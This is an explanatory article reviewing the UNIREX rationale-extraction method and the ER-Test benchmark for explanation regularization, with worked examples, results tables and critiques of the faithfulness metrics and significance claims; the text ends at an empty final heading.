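# UNIREX and ER-Test: Xiang Ren's work on extracting rationales and training models on human ones

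## Background: what a rationale is and how it is judged

A text classifier is a program that reads text and picks a label for it from a fixed list. For example, a sentiment classifier should label the film-review sentence "Still, this flick is fun, and host to some truly excellent sequences" as "positive" rather than "negative". Modern classifiers are neural networks with millions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell why a classifier chose a label by reading those weights. A partial remedy is to highlight the words in the sentence that mattered most to the prediction, which are called the rationale. Researchers call this kind of rationale "extractive" because it consists of words taken from the input. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) used the film sentence in their conference slides for *UNIREX*, a method for producing rationales.

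Suppose one highlight marks "fun" and "truly excellent". Most readers would accept those words as a reason to call the review positive. But suppose, in an invented case, that the classifier was trained on reviews where "flick" usually appeared in positive ones, and that it predicted "positive" mainly because of "flick" and "host". Highlighting those two words would look silly to a reader, but it would correctly show how the classifier reached its prediction.

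Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. By these definitions, the highlight of "fun" and "truly excellent" is plausible, while the highlight of "flick" and "host" is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

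Something close to the "flick" mistake has happened in practice. Dawson (2020) reported for the University of Southern California (USC), in *Context Reduces Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection Algorithms*, that hate-speech classifiers overreact to words such as "black", "gay" and "transgender" because their training data come from places with unusually high rates of abuse, including white supremacist forums. Xiang Ren, a USC computer scientist who co-authored the study Dawson described, said that after such training "the model starts picking up weird patterns and blocking users inappropriately." If a classifier flagged a harmless post because it contained "gay", a faithful rationale would highlight that word and alert a moderator to the fault, while one chosen to look sensible would hide it.

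Asking people whether a rationale looks right therefore cannot establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. They also reject tests of whether people work better with explanations. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when it highlighted content words, and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresented how the model worked.

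### Measuring faithfulness by deletion

The usual way around human judgment is to delete words and run the model again. Let $x$ be the text, $y$ the label the model predicted, $p_y(x)$ the probability it gave that label, and $r$ the rationale. Two measures follow:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p_y(x) - p_y(x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p_y(x) - p_y(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the rationale is deleted, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when only the rationale is kept, so lower is better, despite the name. Suppose the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 on the full film sentence, 0.40 with the rationale deleted and 0.90 with only the rationale kept. Comprehensiveness is then 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, both good scores. If deleting "fun" and "truly excellent" left the probability at 0.93, that highlight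 would get a comprehensiveness of only 0.02, even if readers liked it. Either measure can also be negative. Comprehensiveness is negative when deleting the rationale raises the probability.

The two measures detect different failures. Suppose "fun" and "truly excellent" are each enough on their own for a positive label. A rationale containing only "fun" then has nearly perfect sufficiency but almost no comprehensiveness, because the remaining words still lead to the same prediction. More fundamentally, Jacovi and Goldberg point out that highlights of this kind rest on an assumption they do not endorse, that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. In "not bad", for example, neither word contributes much on its own.

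A rationale that marks the whole text explains nothing, yet its sufficiency is exactly zero, the score of a rationale that loses nothing. Researchers therefore fix the length in advance. A rationale extractor, the function or model that produces the highlight, first scores every token (tokens are the words, word fragments and punctuation marks into which a model splits text). The evaluator then keeps the top k% of tokens. The film sentence has 15 tokens, counting punctuation, so k = 20 keeps three. Chan and colleagues compute both measures at k = 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 and average the results. For a sentence this short, 1% and 5% are both less than one token, so the results at those settings depend on how the program rounds.

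These five settings come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), the benchmark that did most to make comprehensiveness and sufficiency standard. It collects seven English datasets in which people marked the words or sentences that support the correct label. These markings are called human rationales, or gold rationales in the UNIREX paper. The texts range from film reviews to clinical trial reports, and their average length ranges from 16 tokens in one dataset to 4,761 in another. Annotators agreed fairly well but far from perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 to 0.85 on the six datasets where DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

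An easy way to measure plausibility is to check how much the extractor's highlight overlaps with a human rationale. Two overlap scores are common in this literature. Token F1 combines precision (the share of highlighted tokens that people also marked) with recall (the share of human-marked tokens that the highlight caught). AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures overlap from the extractor's raw scores, before a cut-off is applied. Chan and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in both. People marked the words that support the correct label, so when the model predicts the wrong label, a good explanation of its error should differ from the human rationale.

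DeYoung and colleagues' results on film reviews show that plausibility and faithfulness can differ. Every row below uses the same classifier with a different method of scoring words. Attention uses weights inside the network, the gradient method measures how sensitive the prediction is to each word, and LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behavior on altered copies of the text.

| Scoring method, film reviews | Overlap with human rationales (AUPRC, higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
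|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Leaving out the random scores, ranking the methods by human overlap gives the exact reverse of ranking them by comprehensiveness. This pattern does not hold on e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, where LIME came first on all three measures. DeYoung and colleagues did not present their measures as final, and they called the best way to measure faithfulness "an open question".

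### Two earlier ways to get a rationale

Chan and colleagues want rationales that are both faithful and plausible, and a task model (the classifier whose predictions need explaining) that performs as well as before. They found shortcomings in both main families of existing methods.

Attribution algorithms are fixed formulas for scoring words. Some use gradients, which measure how much the predicted label's probability would change if the numbers representing a word changed slightly. Others delete each word in turn and rerun the classifier to see how its output changes. Both kinds work on a finished classifier without affecting its accuracy, and some have mathematical guarantees meant to promote faithfulness. But a formula has no parameters, so human rationales can't be used to train it to highlight as people do. Anyone who wants different highlights has to change the classifier itself.

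The accurate formulas are also slow. Integrated Gradients, one of the most popular, adds up gradients at a series of steps between a blank input and the real one, and using more steps gives a better approximation. On SST, a set of film-review sentences, Chan and colleagues measured a comprehensiveness of 0.119 with 3 steps, 0.265 with 50 and 0.278 with 1,000. The 50-step version took about 12 times as long per sentence as the 3-step version, and the 1,000-step version took about 237 times as long. Nearly all the improvement was therefore reached by 50 steps.

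Select-predict pipelines instead use two modules. A selector reads the whole text and picks some words, and a predictor sees only those words and chooses the label. This design is attractive because the rationale is, by construction, the predictor's only input. DeYoung and colleagues accepted this and did not compute faithfulness scores for such systems. Jacovi and Goldberg disagree, holding that "inherently interpretable" designs must face the same tests as everything else. Chan and colleagues object more narrowly that the construction guarantees sufficiency but not comprehensiveness. If the selector keeps "fun" and drops "truly excellent", the predictor does use "fun", but it might have predicted "positive" just as readily from the dropped words.

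They also object that pipelines are less accurate, because the predictor has to work with most of the text hidden. The ERASER results only partly support this. On film reviews, the best pipeline reached an F1 score (here a measure of correct labels) of 0.920, against 0.970 for a classifier that read everything. On e-SNLI, the scores were 0.917 and 0.960. The two tied at 0.655 on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, and the best pipeline was slightly ahead on FEVER, a claim-checking dataset, at 0.877 to 0.870. The networks differed in design, so none of these comparisons is clean. Pipelines can also be awkward to train. Picking a word is a yes-or-no choice, which blocks the ordinary gradient-based training of the two modules together, so some earlier systems used trial-and-error methods from reinforcement learning. When DeYoung and colleagues trained one such system without human rationales,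 its selector failed on two of the seven datasets, with an overlap score of zero.

The slides for UNIREX slightly overstate the problem when they say existing methods "can only choose up to two" of the three goals. On e-SNLI, LIME beat the other scoring methods on both faithfulness and human overlap without reducing the classifier's performance, although its AUPRC of 0.513 left plenty of room for improvement. It is more accurate to say that a fixed formula cannot learn from human rationales, and that a pipeline that can learn from them is often less accurate. UNIREX instead trains an extractor alongside the task model.

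### The two papers

Aaron Chan, then at USC, led UNIREX, with co-authors Maziar Sanjabi, Lambert Mathias, Liang Tan, Shaoliang Nie, Xiaochang Peng and Hamed Firooz of Meta AI, and Ren of USC. They presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Baltimore in July 2022. The companion paper, *ER-Test*, appeared that December in the Findings volume of EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. Brihi Joshi, Chan and Ziyi Liu, all at USC, contributed equally to it, and their co-authors were Nie, Sanjabi, Firooz and Ren. Ren heads the group behind both papers, the USC INK (Intelligence and Knowledge Discovery) Lab.

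UNIREX produces a rationale for a model's prediction, for a person to read. ER-Test uses rationales that people supply to study explanation regularization, which means training a classifier to rely on the words people consider important. It also uses UNIREX as one of its rationale extractors. In the abstract of a 2021 talk at the University of Illinois, *Teaching Machines through Human Explanations*, Ren had already proposed learning from explanations as a way to make models "more label efficient and reliable". He observed that people can learn to sort documents from a handful of examples, while language systems typically need tens of thousands.

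Whether such teaching appears to work depends on the test data. In-distribution test data come from the same source as the training data, as when a classifier learns from some of a website's film reviews and then labels others from that site. Out-of-distribution data come from a different source or are of a different kind. A classifier that relies on "flick" may do very well on in-distribution data and badly on out-of-distribution data, where the word no longer helps. The hate-speech study that Dawson described included an out-of-distribution test. The researchers took training text from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, and from the white supremacist site Stormfront, then tested the classifiers on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained no hate speech except in quotation. The existing state-of-the-art model was right 77% of the time, and theirs, trained to take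 account of the context around group names, was right 90% of the time. Joshi and colleagues cite this study as one of a few earlier out-of-distribution tests of explanation regularization, all of which they consider too small and too narrow to settle much.

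## UNIREX: training method and benchmark results

UNIREX lets the task model read the whole text, as an ordinary classifier does, and leaves the highlighting to a second trained component, the rationale extractor. Training adjusts both together to reduce a single number called the loss, which is large when the system does badly. Chan and colleagues build the loss from four parts:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha_c L_{\text{comp}} + \alpha_s L_{\text{suff}} + \alpha_p L_{\text{plaus}}$$

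The α weights set how much each explanation loss counts. Chan and colleagues tried 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 for each weight and kept the combination with the best overall score on development data.

The task loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the correct label. A probability of 0.95 costs 0.05, and a probability of 0.40 costs 0.92. Writing CE for this cost, x for the full text and r for the rationale, the two faithfulness losses are:

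$$L_{\text{comp}} = \max(-m_c,\; CE(x) - CE(x \setminus r)) + m_c$$

$$L_{\text{suff}} = \max(-m_s,\; CE(r) - CE(x)) + m_s$$

In the film sentence example, the probability is 0.95 on the full text and 0.40 without the rationale. The difference in cross-entropy loss is 0.05 − 0.92 = −0.87. With a margin $m_c$ of 1 (an invented value), the comprehensiveness loss is 0.13. If deletion cut the probability to 0.10, the difference would be −2.25, the formula would replace it with −1, and the comprehensiveness loss would be zero. Without the margin, training could keep lowering this loss indefinitely by making the classifier more and more wrong about the shortened text.

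The sufficiency loss works the same way on the rationale alone, and falls as the classifier assigns the correct label a higher probability based on those words. Both losses are averages over several rationale lengths. They use the correct label because the predicted label, which the test measures use, keeps changing during training.

The plausibility loss treats each token as a yes-or-no question: did a person mark it? If $s_t$ is the extractor's probability of "yes" for token t, and $h_t$ is 1 for a marked token and 0 otherwise, then:

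$$L_{\text{plaus}} = -\sum_t \left[h_t \log s_t + (1-h_t)\log(1-s_t)\right]$$

This is binary cross-entropy, which Chan and colleagues name as their loss. The formula they print has only the first term, which on its own would reward an extractor for highlighting everything.

### What each network learns

Chan and colleagues built two main versions of UNIREX. The Dual LM has two separate networks, one to classify and one to highlight. The Shared LM has one encoder, the large part of the network that turns text into numbers, and two small output layers, one for the label and one for the token scores.

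The choice matters because each token is either in the top k% or not. A slight rise in a word's score usually leaves the same words selected and the loss unchanged, so gradient-based training cannot use the loss to improve the scores. In the Dual LM, the faithfulness losses therefore never update the extractor. It learns only from human rationales, and by default its input is only the text, not the classifier's prediction. The faithfulness losses instead train the task model to depend on whatever the extractor highlights. In the Shared LM, they also change the common encoder, which can shift the highlights indirectly.

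On SST, a set of film-review sentences, adding faithfulness losses to a Dual LM raised its comprehensiveness from 0.142 to 0.319. The highlights matched human ones about equally well in both cases (AUPRC of 0.844 and 0.858), so nearly all the change must have come from the classifier.

Chan and colleagues showed this more clearly with an ablation, an experiment that swaps out one component. They replaced the extractor with highlights from a fixed source and trained only the task model to fit them. The first row below shows, for comparison, an ordinary classifier explained by Integrated Gradients with 3 steps.

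| Highlights used in faithfulness training, SST | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No faithfulness training | 0.119 | 0.258 |
| Random words | 0.171 | 0.327 |
| Human rationales | 0.232 | 0.249 |
| Inverse of the human rationales | 0.242 | 0.357 |
| 3-step Integrated Gradients | 0.292 | 0.171 |

After training on random highlights, comprehensiveness was higher than for untrained Integrated Gradients, while sufficiency was worse. That is the pattern to expect if the classifier had simply become less confident whenever words were missing. Even the words that people had left unmarked scored about as well on comprehensiveness as the words they had marked. (The gap between 0.232 and 0.242 is well within the variation between runs.)

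If UNIREX training makes a classifier depend on "fun" and "truly excellent", then highlighting those words is faithful to the trained classifier. But the highlights reveal little about how the classifier worked before UNIREX training. A moderator who wants to know why an existing hate-speech filter flagged a post still needs an attribution algorithm.

Wrong predictions are also harder to explain, since the extractor imitates human evidence for the correct label. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) measured this on REFER, a successor to UNIREX that uses similar losses but estimates a gradient through the top-k step by comparing the highlight before and after a small change to the scores. On e-SNLI, REFER's sufficiency was 0.049 when the classifier was right and 0.157 when it was wrong, so the highlights were less faithful where a user would most want an explanation. REFER still beat the earlier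 methods on UNIREX's composite score, by 11% on e-SNLI and by 3% on CoS-E, a set of commonsense multiple-choice questions.

### The benchmark results

Chan and colleagues ran every system on BigBird-Base, a pretrained network that accepts up to 4,096 tokens. They used five English datasets: SST, Movies (which has longer film reviews), CoS-E, MultiRC and e-SNLI. They trained each system three times from different random starting points and averaged the results. For each rival method that could learn from human rationales, they also built a version that did, marked "+P".

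The UNIREX paper introduced Normalized Relative Gain (NRG) to compare systems on faithfulness, plausibility and task performance together. It rescales each raw measure so that the worst method in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1. The faithfulness score is the average of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the plausibility score is the average of AUPRC and token F1, and the composite is the mean of the faithfulness, plausibility and task scores.

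UNIREX's headline result is a 32.9% relative gain over the strongest baseline, a select-predict pipeline called A2R+P. UNIREX's Shared LM averages a composite score of 0.820 over the five datasets, against 0.617 for A2R+P. Averaging the appendix scores separately for each goal shows that this lead comes entirely from task performance, where the Shared LM scores 0.956 and A2R+P scores 0.194. The two systems are nearly tied on plausibility, at 0.976 and 0.978, and A2R+P is ahead on faithfulness, 0.678 to 0.529.

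The table gives faithfulness NRG by dataset for both full versions of UNIREX, A2R+P, and the plain gradient method, which needs no extra training. The last two columns show how well the classifiers label text (accuracy on SST and CoS-E, F1 on the others).

| Dataset | Gradient, faithfulness | A2R+P, faithfulness | Dual LM, faithfulness | Shared LM, faithfulness | A2R+P, task (%) | Dual LM, task (%) |
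|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.337 | 0.953 | 0.756 | 0.807 | 81.3 | 93.8 |
| Movies | 0.457 | 0.764 | 0.326 | 0.362 | 73.2 | 94.3 |
| CoS-E | 0.504 | 0.500 | 0.492 | 0.494 | 20.9 | 62.5 |
| MultiRC | 0.462 | 0.422 | 0.327 | 0.377 | 41.4 | 67.5 |
| e-SNLI | 0.518 | 0.751 | 0.588 | 0.603 | 77.3 | 90.5 |

A2R+P beats both UNIREX versions on faithfulness in every dataset, but its select-predict design guarantees a sufficiency of zero, the best possible score. On CoS-E, where questions have five answer choices, its accuracy was 20.9%, about what guessing would get, and its comprehensiveness was 0.001, the worst of any method. The best sufficiency score and the worst comprehensiveness score average to 0.500, which puts A2R+P ahead of UNIREX on faithfulness even though it has learned almost nothing about the task.

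The gradient method, a simple formula applied to an ordinary classifier, scores higher on faithfulness than either full version of UNIREX on three of the five datasets. On MultiRC, it does better on both raw faithfulness measures, with a comprehensiveness of 0.222 against 0.135 for the Dual LM and 0.198 for the Shared LM. But UNIREX's rationales on those three datasets are closer to human ones. On MultiRC, its AUPRC is about 0.72, compared with 0.22 for the gradient method.

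### How the score depends on who is being compared

Because NRG is relative, a system's score can change when another system is added or removed. On SST, for example, the Dual LM's comprehensiveness of 0.319 scores 1 because it is the best of the 16 methods. Sufficiency ranges from 0.342 for the worst method to 0 for the best, so the Dual LM's 0.167 scores (0.342 − 0.167) / 0.342 = 0.512. Its faithfulness score is the mean of the two, 0.756. It is best on both overlap measures, so its plausibility score is 1.000. Accuracy ranges from 78.78% to 94.86%, so its 93.81% scores (93.81 − 78.78) / (94.86 − 78.78) = 0.935. Its composite score is (0.756 + 1.000 + 0.935) / 3 = 0.897.

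Removing the four select-predict pipelines from the comparison changes the ranking, even though the remaining systems are the same. (Chan and colleagues do not do this; the calculation here uses their raw scores.) The lowest remaining accuracy is 92.97%, so 93.81% now earns only 0.84 / 1.89 = 0.44. The Dual LM's composite falls to about 0.74 and the Shared LM's to 0.71. The version trained without any faithfulness loss, previously well behind at 0.770, stays at about 0.77 and takes the lead. The weak pipelines had widened the accuracy range so much that differences of a point or so between the good classifiers hardly affected the composite. How much one point of accuracy should matter is a judgment for the user, but under NRG it depends on which systems happen to be included.

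### Few human rationales, new tasks and cheaper explanations

UNIREX needs few human rationales, which are expensive to collect. With rationales for just 0.5% of SST's 6,920 training sentences, or about 35 sentences, both full versions reached an AUPRC of around 0.75, compared with 0.449 for random scores. With all the rationales, the two versions reached 0.858 and 0.826. UNIREX makes do with so few by oversampling the annotated sentences. They make up half of each training batch, so each of the 35 comes up about 200 times per pass through the data. The pattern was similar on CoS-E.

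Chan and colleagues also took systems trained on SST and ran them, without further training, on five other datasets. Two were sentiment tasks (Yelp and Amazon reviews), and the other three covered hate speech, offensive language and irony, which the systems had not been trained to detect. The Dual LM detected hate speech very poorly, with an F1 of 10.4 out of 100. Yet its rationales on that dataset scored better than those of 3-step Integrated Gradients on both comprehensiveness (0.167 against 0.135) and sufficiency (0.115 against 0.245). This is possible because faithfulness concerns what drove a prediction, whether or not the prediction was right. Chan and colleagues write that only the Dual LM had comprehensiveness above sufficiency on every dataset, but their table shows the same for the Shared LM. The Dual LM's comprehensiveness did fall as the datasets became less like SST, from 0.319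 on SST itself to 0.265 on Yelp and 0.140 on offensive language.

Speed is the clearest practical gain. The Dual LM highlights a sentence about 9 times as fast as 3-step Integrated Gradients and 2,200 times as fast as the 1,000-step version. The main comparison uses 3 steps to keep the amount of computation similar, but Integrated Gradients has its lowest comprehensiveness at that setting. With 1,000 steps, it scores 0.278, close to the Dual LM's 0.319, which had a standard deviation of 0.090 between runs. On the original NRG scale for SST, using 1,000 steps would raise Integrated Gradients' faithfulness score from 0.297 to about 0.65. UNIREX would still lead at 0.756, but much of its apparent advantage over this baseline came from using only 3 steps.

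### Training on the test

UNIREX trains on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the same two measures used to evaluate its faithfulness. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how misleading scores on these measures can be. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it.) They put an ordinary classifier inside a wrapper that detects whether a text is complete, contains only the rationale, or has the rationale missing. Complete texts go to the original classifier. For the other two kinds, the wrapper returns whatever confidence gives the best score.

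On film reviews, the wrapper raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 when highlights were selected by attention. The classifier's F1 stayed at 92.4, and its highlights and its predictions on complete reviews generally did not change. Even random highlights reached 0.65 with the wrapper, compared with 0.38 for LIME without it. Most of the gain was in comprehensiveness because sufficiency had little room to improve.

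Hsia and colleagues did not test UNIREX, which has no built-in detector. But its losses reward the same behavior: low confidence in the correct label when the rationale is missing and high confidence when only the rationale is present. A large network could learn on its own to recognize text with words removed. The ablation with random highlights suggests that this happens to some degree. UNIREX's scores also carried over to new tasks, as a general reaction to missing words would, but neither result proves that the network learned such a reaction.

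Training a model on texts with words removed can reasonably be defended, because deletion tests are doubtful for ordinary classifiers too. Text with missing words looks unlike anything in their training data, so a drop in confidence may reflect that unfamiliarity rather than the loss of important words. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argued for testing on inputs that resemble the training data, and proposed adding randomly masked copies of the training texts to that data. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) supports their concern. It found that on completely masked text, classifiers with ordinary training did worse than always guessing the most common label. Including masked text in training fixed this without hurting performance on normal text. *Scaling Inherently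 Interpretable Language Models* (2026) goes further and makes such training part of the definition of faithfulness. Under that definition, a test counts only if the model has trained on, or been explicitly regularized for, the altered inputs the test uses.

UNIREX meets that condition, since its task model sees shortened texts throughout training. However, its comprehensiveness loss trains the model to do badly when the highlighted words are missing, even if the remaining words would support the right answer. This directly trains the model to score well on the deletion test. Random masking instead makes the test fairer, because it trains a classifier to make the best guess it can from the words that remain.

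Chan and colleagues write that "UNIREX is not tailored for any specific metric", and a user could indeed substitute another faithfulness loss. However, all the faithfulness results they report use these two measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The closest they come to an independent check is an ablation of the Shared LM on SST. Trained on the comprehensiveness loss alone, it reached a comprehensiveness of 0.350 but a sufficiency of 0.310, which is worse than that of untrained Integrated Gradients. Trained on the sufficiency loss alone, it reached a sufficiency of 0.152 but a comprehensiveness of only 0.166. Each loss mostly improved its own measure. This may not indicate a problem, since the two measures detect different failures, but it gives little reason to expect gains on a third measure.

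The methods might well rank differently on a third measure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a test of whether the word scores add up to the change in the model's output between a reference input and the real one. Integrated Gradients is designed so that its scores approach this total as the number of steps grows, while UNIREX's learned extractor has no such guarantee.

### Do deletion measures hold for large language models?

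Researchers still rely on the two measures. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, calls them "widely adopted", and *Noiser* (2025) says they capture faithfulness effectively. But because deleting words treats every word in the rationale as equally important, *Noiser* uses a softer version that blurs each word in proportion to its score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects the softer versions for the amount of information removed, which varies with how each method spreads its scores.

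The most direct test is in *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026). They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and compared each highlight with 50 random highlights of the same size. They removed the unhighlighted words either by deleting them or by replacing them with words from other examples. In 18 of 56 English set-ups with deletion, the highlights did worse than random ones. The removal method could reverse the result. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention highlights beat random ones 86.4% of the time with deletion but 42.6% with replacement. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, both figures were about 77%, which is much better evidence that the highlights matter.

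Basu and Chakraborty also compared their test with ERASER-style scores on 120 set-ups where the units were steps in a model's written reasoning. On comprehensiveness, the verdicts differed in 44% of cases, and the ERASER-style score was the favorable one in 92% of those. Removing almost any step hurt the output, so randomly chosen steps also scored well. UNIREX's results don't include an equivalent control, which would test random highlights of the same length on the same trained classifier.

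Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that deleting words can work at all as a test of the explanations large language models write about themselves. A model may still predict a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word is deleted, because it relies on prior knowledge. It may also change its answer because a comma is missing, refuse to answer when the text is garbled, or answer differently on a second run. Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that an unchanged prediction can be evidence against an explanation that credited the deleted words. Their objections apply more to any attempt to use UNIREX's training losses on a modern chatbot than to UNIREX's own small classifiers, which take no prompt and pick from a fixed list of labels.

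## ER-Test: whether training on human rationales helps on unfamiliar data

UNIREX uses human rationales to train an extractor which words to highlight. Explanation regularization (ER) uses the same markings to train the classifier itself, for example by penalizing it for relying on "flick" when people marked "fun" and "truly excellent". Joshi and colleagues built ER-Test to find out whether this helps on text where "flick" no longer predicts the label.

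The training loss has two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_{\text{ER}}\,\Phi(\hat{r}, \dot{r})$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the label. In the second term, $\hat{r}$ is the machine rationale, which scores each token between 0 and 1 for how much it supports the correct label, and $\dot{r}$ is the human rationale, with 1 for each marked token and 0 for the rest. The function Φ measures the distance between them, and λ sets the weight of that distance (1 in the main experiments). Because the machine rationale comes from the classifier's own gradients or attention weights, training to reduce the penalty can change how the classifier works. Testing requires no human rationales.

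Joshi and colleagues cite earlier work on training models with human rationales, including *Right for the Right Reasons*, a 2017 paper by Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez on training models by constraining their explanations, and the hate-speech study that Ren co-wrote. For the hate-speech study, the researchers wrote a list of group names such as "black", "Muslim" and "gay", then treated every listed word as unimportant and every other word as important, so nobody had to mark up individual posts.

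### Measuring the distance between rationales

Joshi and colleagues compare six choices of Φ, which they call alignment criteria. Mean absolute error is the average gap between the machine's score and the human mark. Order loss only concerns ranking. It penalizes a marked token when some unmarked token has a higher score:

$$\Phi_{\text{order}} = \sum_{t\,\text{marked}} \left(\min\left(\frac{\hat{r}_t}{\max_{j\,\text{unmarked}} \hat{r}_j} - 1,\; 0\right)\right)^2$$

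In an invented three-word text, people marked only "fun", and the classifier scores "fun" at 0.6, "flick" at 0.5 and "this" at 0.1. The mean absolute error is (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.33, so training on it would keep pushing the scores toward 1, 0 and 0. The order loss is already zero because "fun" ranks first. If the score for "fun" dropped to 0.4, the order loss would be (0.4/0.5 − 1)² = 0.04.

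The other four criteria are mean squared error, Huber loss, binary cross-entropy and KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are). Huber loss is normally a compromise between squared and absolute error, but with scores between 0 and 1, the version in ER-Test always equals half the squared error. It therefore differs from mean squared error only in the weight of the penalty, so the gap between their results indicates how unstable the experiments are.

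### Three kinds of unfamiliar data

All the classifiers use BigBird-Base, the network from the UNIREX experiments. The sentiment classifiers are trained on film-review sentences from SST. The inference classifiers are trained on e-SNLI, whose sentences are image captions, to tell whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The workshop version of ER-Test, which Joshi and colleagues presented in July 2022, illustrates the tests with variations on the positive sentence "Nolan is a great director".

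An unseen dataset has the same task but text from a different source, such as a tweet praising an airline. ER-Test tests the sentiment classifiers on Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and Movies, a set of much longer film reviews. It tests the inference classifiers on MNLI, which mixes written and spoken English on many subjects.

A contrast set consists of real test examples with small edits that often change the right answer. For instance, editing a positive sentence to read "Nolan is an awful director" changes the right answer to negative. The main score is contrast consistency, the percentage of examples for which the classifier labels the original and all its edited versions correctly. The sentiment set comes from IMDb film reviews, and the inference set is called LIT.

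Functional tests check one skill at a time, using sentences written from templates. Logic tests include negation ("Nolan is not a great director"), and robustness tests add typos ("Nloan is a great director") or stray web handles. Vocabulary tests change the wording. Entity tests swap names, places or numbers, and the model should still label "Rajeev is a great director" as positive.

### Results against ordinary training

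Joshi and colleagues took machine rationales from three sources: UNIREX, the attention weights in the classifier's last layer, and Input×Gradient, which multiplies the numbers representing a word by the gradient. The table leaves out UNIREX, whose results come later.

| Test | No ER | Input×Gradient, absolute error | Input×Gradient, order loss | Attention, absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST accuracy (familiar) | 94.22 | 94.11 | 94.37 | 93.89 |
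| Amazon accuracy | 90.72 | 92.02 | 89.47 | 92.18 |
| Yelp accuracy | 92.07 | 94.55 | 87.95 | 94.75 |
| Movies accuracy | 89.83 | 95.50 | 84.50 | 96.17 |
| IMDb contrast consistency | 73.90 | 81.48 | 69.74 | 81.28 |
| e-SNLI F1 (familiar) | 76.18 | 78.77 | 79.11 | 76.94 |
| MNLI F1 | 46.15 | 52.41 | 55.26 | 50.26 |
| LIT contrast consistency | 16.84 | 17.48 | 16.20 | 17.97 |

With absolute error, ER barely changes accuracy on SST but raises it on all three unseen sentiment datasets, a gain that testing only on SST would have missed. Order loss with Input×Gradient works best on MNLI but lowers the score on Movies by more than five points. On LIT, none of the methods in the table scores much above 17%, so the higher MNLI scores did not come with better handling of small changes in meaning.

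The functional tests are harder to interpret. Input×Gradient with order loss had the lowest average failure rate, and most Input×Gradient versions beat ordinary training. But before averaging, Joshi and colleagues rescale each kind of test by its best and worst results, much as NRG does, so a small difference on one kind can count as much as a large difference on another. Among the Input×Gradient sentiment models and the baseline, for example, failure rates differ by less than half a point on entity tests and by about nine points on logic tests. On the inference task, every Input×Gradient version for which they list detailed results did worse than the baseline when a test replaced an entity in one of the sentences.

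### How firm the gains are

Each figure is the mean of three training runs, and scores often vary noticeably between runs. The baseline's 89.83 on Movies has a standard deviation of 6.79. Runs scoring 94, 93.5 and 82, for example, would give that mean and standard deviation, so one low-scoring run could account for most of the apparent gain.

Joshi and colleagues compare each ER model with the baseline using a one-sided Welch's t-test, and name Input×Gradient with absolute error as a significant improvement on unseen data. Recalculating the test from their published means and standard deviations gives p-values of about 0.14 for Movies and 0.12 for Yelp, both above their threshold of 0.05. The MNLI gain with order loss passes, at about 0.03. But the table of unseen-dataset results alone involves 108 such comparisons, and they mention no correction for multiple testing. If ER had no effect,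 we would still expect about five of the 108 to pass. A one-sided test also can't detect harm, such as the drop on Movies with order loss.

Small changes in settings also affect the results. In an appendix to the workshop version, Joshi and colleagues vary the penalty's weight when using Input×Gradient with absolute error. Accuracy on Movies is 95.50 at weights of 1 and 100, but 90.67 at 10. The dip at 10 has no obvious explanation other than chance.

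The inference results have a bigger problem, which is a weak baseline. Without ER, the e-SNLI classifier scores an F1 of 76.18 on its own test data and 46.15 on MNLI. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini used the same network, also without human rationales, and got 90.48 and 74.80. UNIREX's classifiers also reached about 90 on e-SNLI. The best MNLI score in ER-Test, 55.26, is therefore almost 20 points below what this network can reach without rationales. Joshi and colleagues do not explain the low baseline scores. Their published code has an option to train on a sample of a large dataset, which could lower the scores, but nothing confirms that they used it here. ER may help a poorly trained inference classifier, perhaps because it has more to gain from any extra information, but these results are weak evidence of how ER affects a well-trained one.

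### Word lists and smaller sets of rationales

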